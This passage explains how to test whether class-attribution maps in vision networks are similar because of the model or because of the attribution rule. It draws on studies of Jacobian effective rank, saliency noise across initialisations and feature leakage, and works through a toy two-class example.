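Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, measured true derivatives in 26 pretrained image encoders, which turn an image into a vector instead of class scores. They estimated the singular values from 32 random directions and computed

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

This effective rank uses $\sigma_i$ where the participation ratio uses $\sigma_i^2$, so it gives weak directions more weight. For singular values of 10 and 1, the effective rank is 1.20 and the participation ratio is 1.02.

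They computed the score for trained and untrained versions of every encoder, using images of random noise. A selection of the results shows how much the effect of training varies:

| Encoder | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins, ResNet-50 | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 31.7 | 18.3 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | 23.1 | 12.6 |
| ConvNeXt Base, supervised | 31.9 | 7.0 |
| Average of all 26 | 30.9 | 18.4 |

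Training lowered the score of every encoder. The score can't exceed 32 because the probe uses 32 directions, and many untrained encoders almost reach this limit. Their full Jacobians may have many more directions, so the true reduction could be larger than the table suggests. The drop in scores is good evidence that training concentrates the true Jacobian, but none of the average scores is close to 1.

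Chung and Kim also tested whether each encoder could match an image of two shapes to another with the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours. On natural images, the effective rank correlated with accuracy on this task at $r=0.69$. The concentration therefore seems to be related to how the encoders behave when inputs change, as the criterion requires.

However, architecture may confound the correlation. The three most accurate encoders, which also have the highest effective ranks, are the only ones built on ResNet-50. The correlation held under separate controls for output vector length and parameter count, but these don't remove every difference in architecture. A second test avoids the problem by comparing only versions of CLIP, 13 in all, on matching natural images to captions. The correlation there was also $r=0.69$.

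### Why a true gradient can still mislead

A gradient can describe a network exactly and still be a poor guide to the data. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet-18 classifiers on Imagenette, starting from different random weights. The classifiers' validation accuracies were all between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their gradient maps for the same image and class differed considerably.

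To measure this, the authors took the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's gradient across the networks, and divided the norm of $\mu$ by the norm of $\sigma$. The average ratio $R$ lay between 0.44 and 0.59 in their main results. If the deviations of different networks are independent, the cosine similarity between the maps of two networks is about

$$\frac{R^2}{1+R^2},$$

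which is 0.16 to 0.26 here. Two networks of nearly equal accuracy therefore give maps about 75 to 81 degrees apart.

The random starting weights don't explain all of this. When every network started from the same weights but still differed in factors such as the order of the training images, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT also varied strongly, so none of these methods avoids the problem by preserving class differences.

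Averaging over $n$ independently trained networks increases the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so twelve networks would raise it from 0.59 to about 2. This is useful for a researcher who wants to know which features of a tissue image predict tumour growth, but not for someone investigating one particular classifier, because the traces of initialisation that averaging reduces are part of that classifier's behaviour.

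*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether noise in attribution maps encodes real features of the model or results from limitations of the method. A plain gradient is an exact derivative, so its noise can't come from a faulty backward rule. But the derivative may still poorly describe how the network responds to larger changes.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found a different problem by using images in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image had two blocks, one above the other. One block held a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the other held a patch with no information about the class. The digit was in the top block in some images and in the bottom block in others.

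In ordinary trained networks, the gradient highlighted both blocks. The authors call this feature leakage because the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They prove that it occurs in a very wide one-hidden-layer network on a simplified version of the task.

The gradient correctly shows where a change in the input would affect the score, but people often read it as showing what the network has used. Suppose the score is $x_1+x_2$, where either pixel may carry the evidence, and the input is $(1,0)$. Only the first pixel contributes to the score, but the gradient is $(1,1)$ because evidence in the second pixel would raise the score just as much.

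In networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations (small input changes designed to cause errors), the gradients highlighted only the digit. So feature leakage depends on the model, even when the backward rule stays the same.

Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on ordinary photographs. They trained new networks on images reduced to their highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels and compared the accuracies. Gradients failed this test for some standard networks but passed it for small fully connected networks on street-view house numbers. Retraining shows which pixels contain information about the class, but not which ones the original network used, because the new network can learn different features.

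### A sequence of checks

Suppose the z+ rule produces maps for classes A and B that look the same. The two toy networks, which differ only in class B's weights, show how to find out why. Both take the input $(2,1)$.

| Check | B's weights: 1, −1, 3 | B's weights: 4, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the z+ maps for A and B | 0.997 | 1 |
| Median absolute CSC, z+ rule | 0.997 | 1 |
| Median absolute CSC, plain gradient | 0.76 | 1 |
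| Singular values of the true Jacobian | 3.26, 1.84 | 7.07, 0 |
| Change in A and B when $x_1$ rises by 0.1 | +0.3, 0 | +0.3, +0.6 |
| Change in A and B when $x_2$ rises by 0.1 | +0.1, +0.2 | +0.1, +0.2 |
| Change in A and B when we set $x_1$ to 0 | −4, +2 | −4, −7 |
| Change in A and B when we set $x_2$ to 0 | −1, −2 | −1, −2 |

The first two checks can't distinguish the networks. The third can. For 2×2 chains, the median absolute CSC is exactly $1/\sqrt{1+q^2}$ with

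$$q=\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2},$$

and two unrelated random directions in the plane give 0.71. The gradient of the first network is close to this value, so the z+ rule caused the concentration. The second network has a rank-1 Jacobian, so the identical maps may be right.

We compare the second network with an untrained version to see where its concentration comes from. Suppose it began training with the weights of the first network. The gradient's CSC then rose from 0.76 to 1 during training, so the network learned to treat the classes alike near this input. Under the z+ rule, CSC was already 0.997 at the start, so the change would be hard to detect with that rule. For a real network, it is better to use several untrained versions, since a single random draw may be unusual.

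The last rows of the table show how the scores change when a feature is removed. In the first network, removing $x_1$ lowers A's score and raises B's. In the second, removing either feature lowers both scores, and the two pairs of drops, $(4,1)$ and $(7,2)$, have a cosine similarity of 0.9994. The pairs aren't exactly proportional because setting $x_1$ to 0 switches one hidden unit off and another on. So the rank-1 Jacobian describes the second network's behaviour well here, but not perfectly.

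For an image classifier, one can blur or replace a patch and record the scores of both classes, whereas the blurring benchmarks record only one. Trying several replacements is better than using one, because a blurred or blank patch may be unlike anything in the training data.

The spectrum can show concentration that is real in the class scores but irrelevant to the prediction. This is because the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the same result when the same amount is added to every score. For example, if we add $100(x_1+x_2)$ to both scores in the first network, the gradients become $(103,101)$ and $(100,102)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. The difference between them is still $(3,-1)$, and every probability stays the same.

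The gradient of a probability removes this common part. As Woerl and colleagues show, if class $i$ has score $f_i$ and probability $p_i$,

$$\nabla p_i=p_i\Big(\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j\Big).$$

This gradient vanishes as a probability approaches 0 or 1, which makes it hard to use on confident predictions. Subtracting the unweighted average of the class gradients before computing the singular values is safer, as is explaining the difference between two scores directly.

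The outcomes can combine in several ways:

| Maps under the modified rule | True gradients of the classes | Response to larger changes | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | Different for each class | The method lost the difference |
| Same | Same | Scores change in proportion | The model treats the classes alike near this input |
| Same | Nearly the same, but different after subtracting their average | Both scores change together, but the gap between them also changes | The model's scores share a large common part; a contrast between classes is more informative |
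| Same | Same | Different for each class | The concentration is real but local, and the gradient misses the difference |
| Same | Confined to a few directions, but still different | Different for each class | The model concentrates, and the method removes what remains |
| Different | Same | Scores change in proportion | The method adds a difference that the model doesn't have |
| Same | Not measured | Not measured | Undecided |

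The fifth outcome is likely for trained residual networks under the z+ rule. Their true Jacobians may concentrate on only about as many directions as there are classes, and the rule then reduces these to nearly one.
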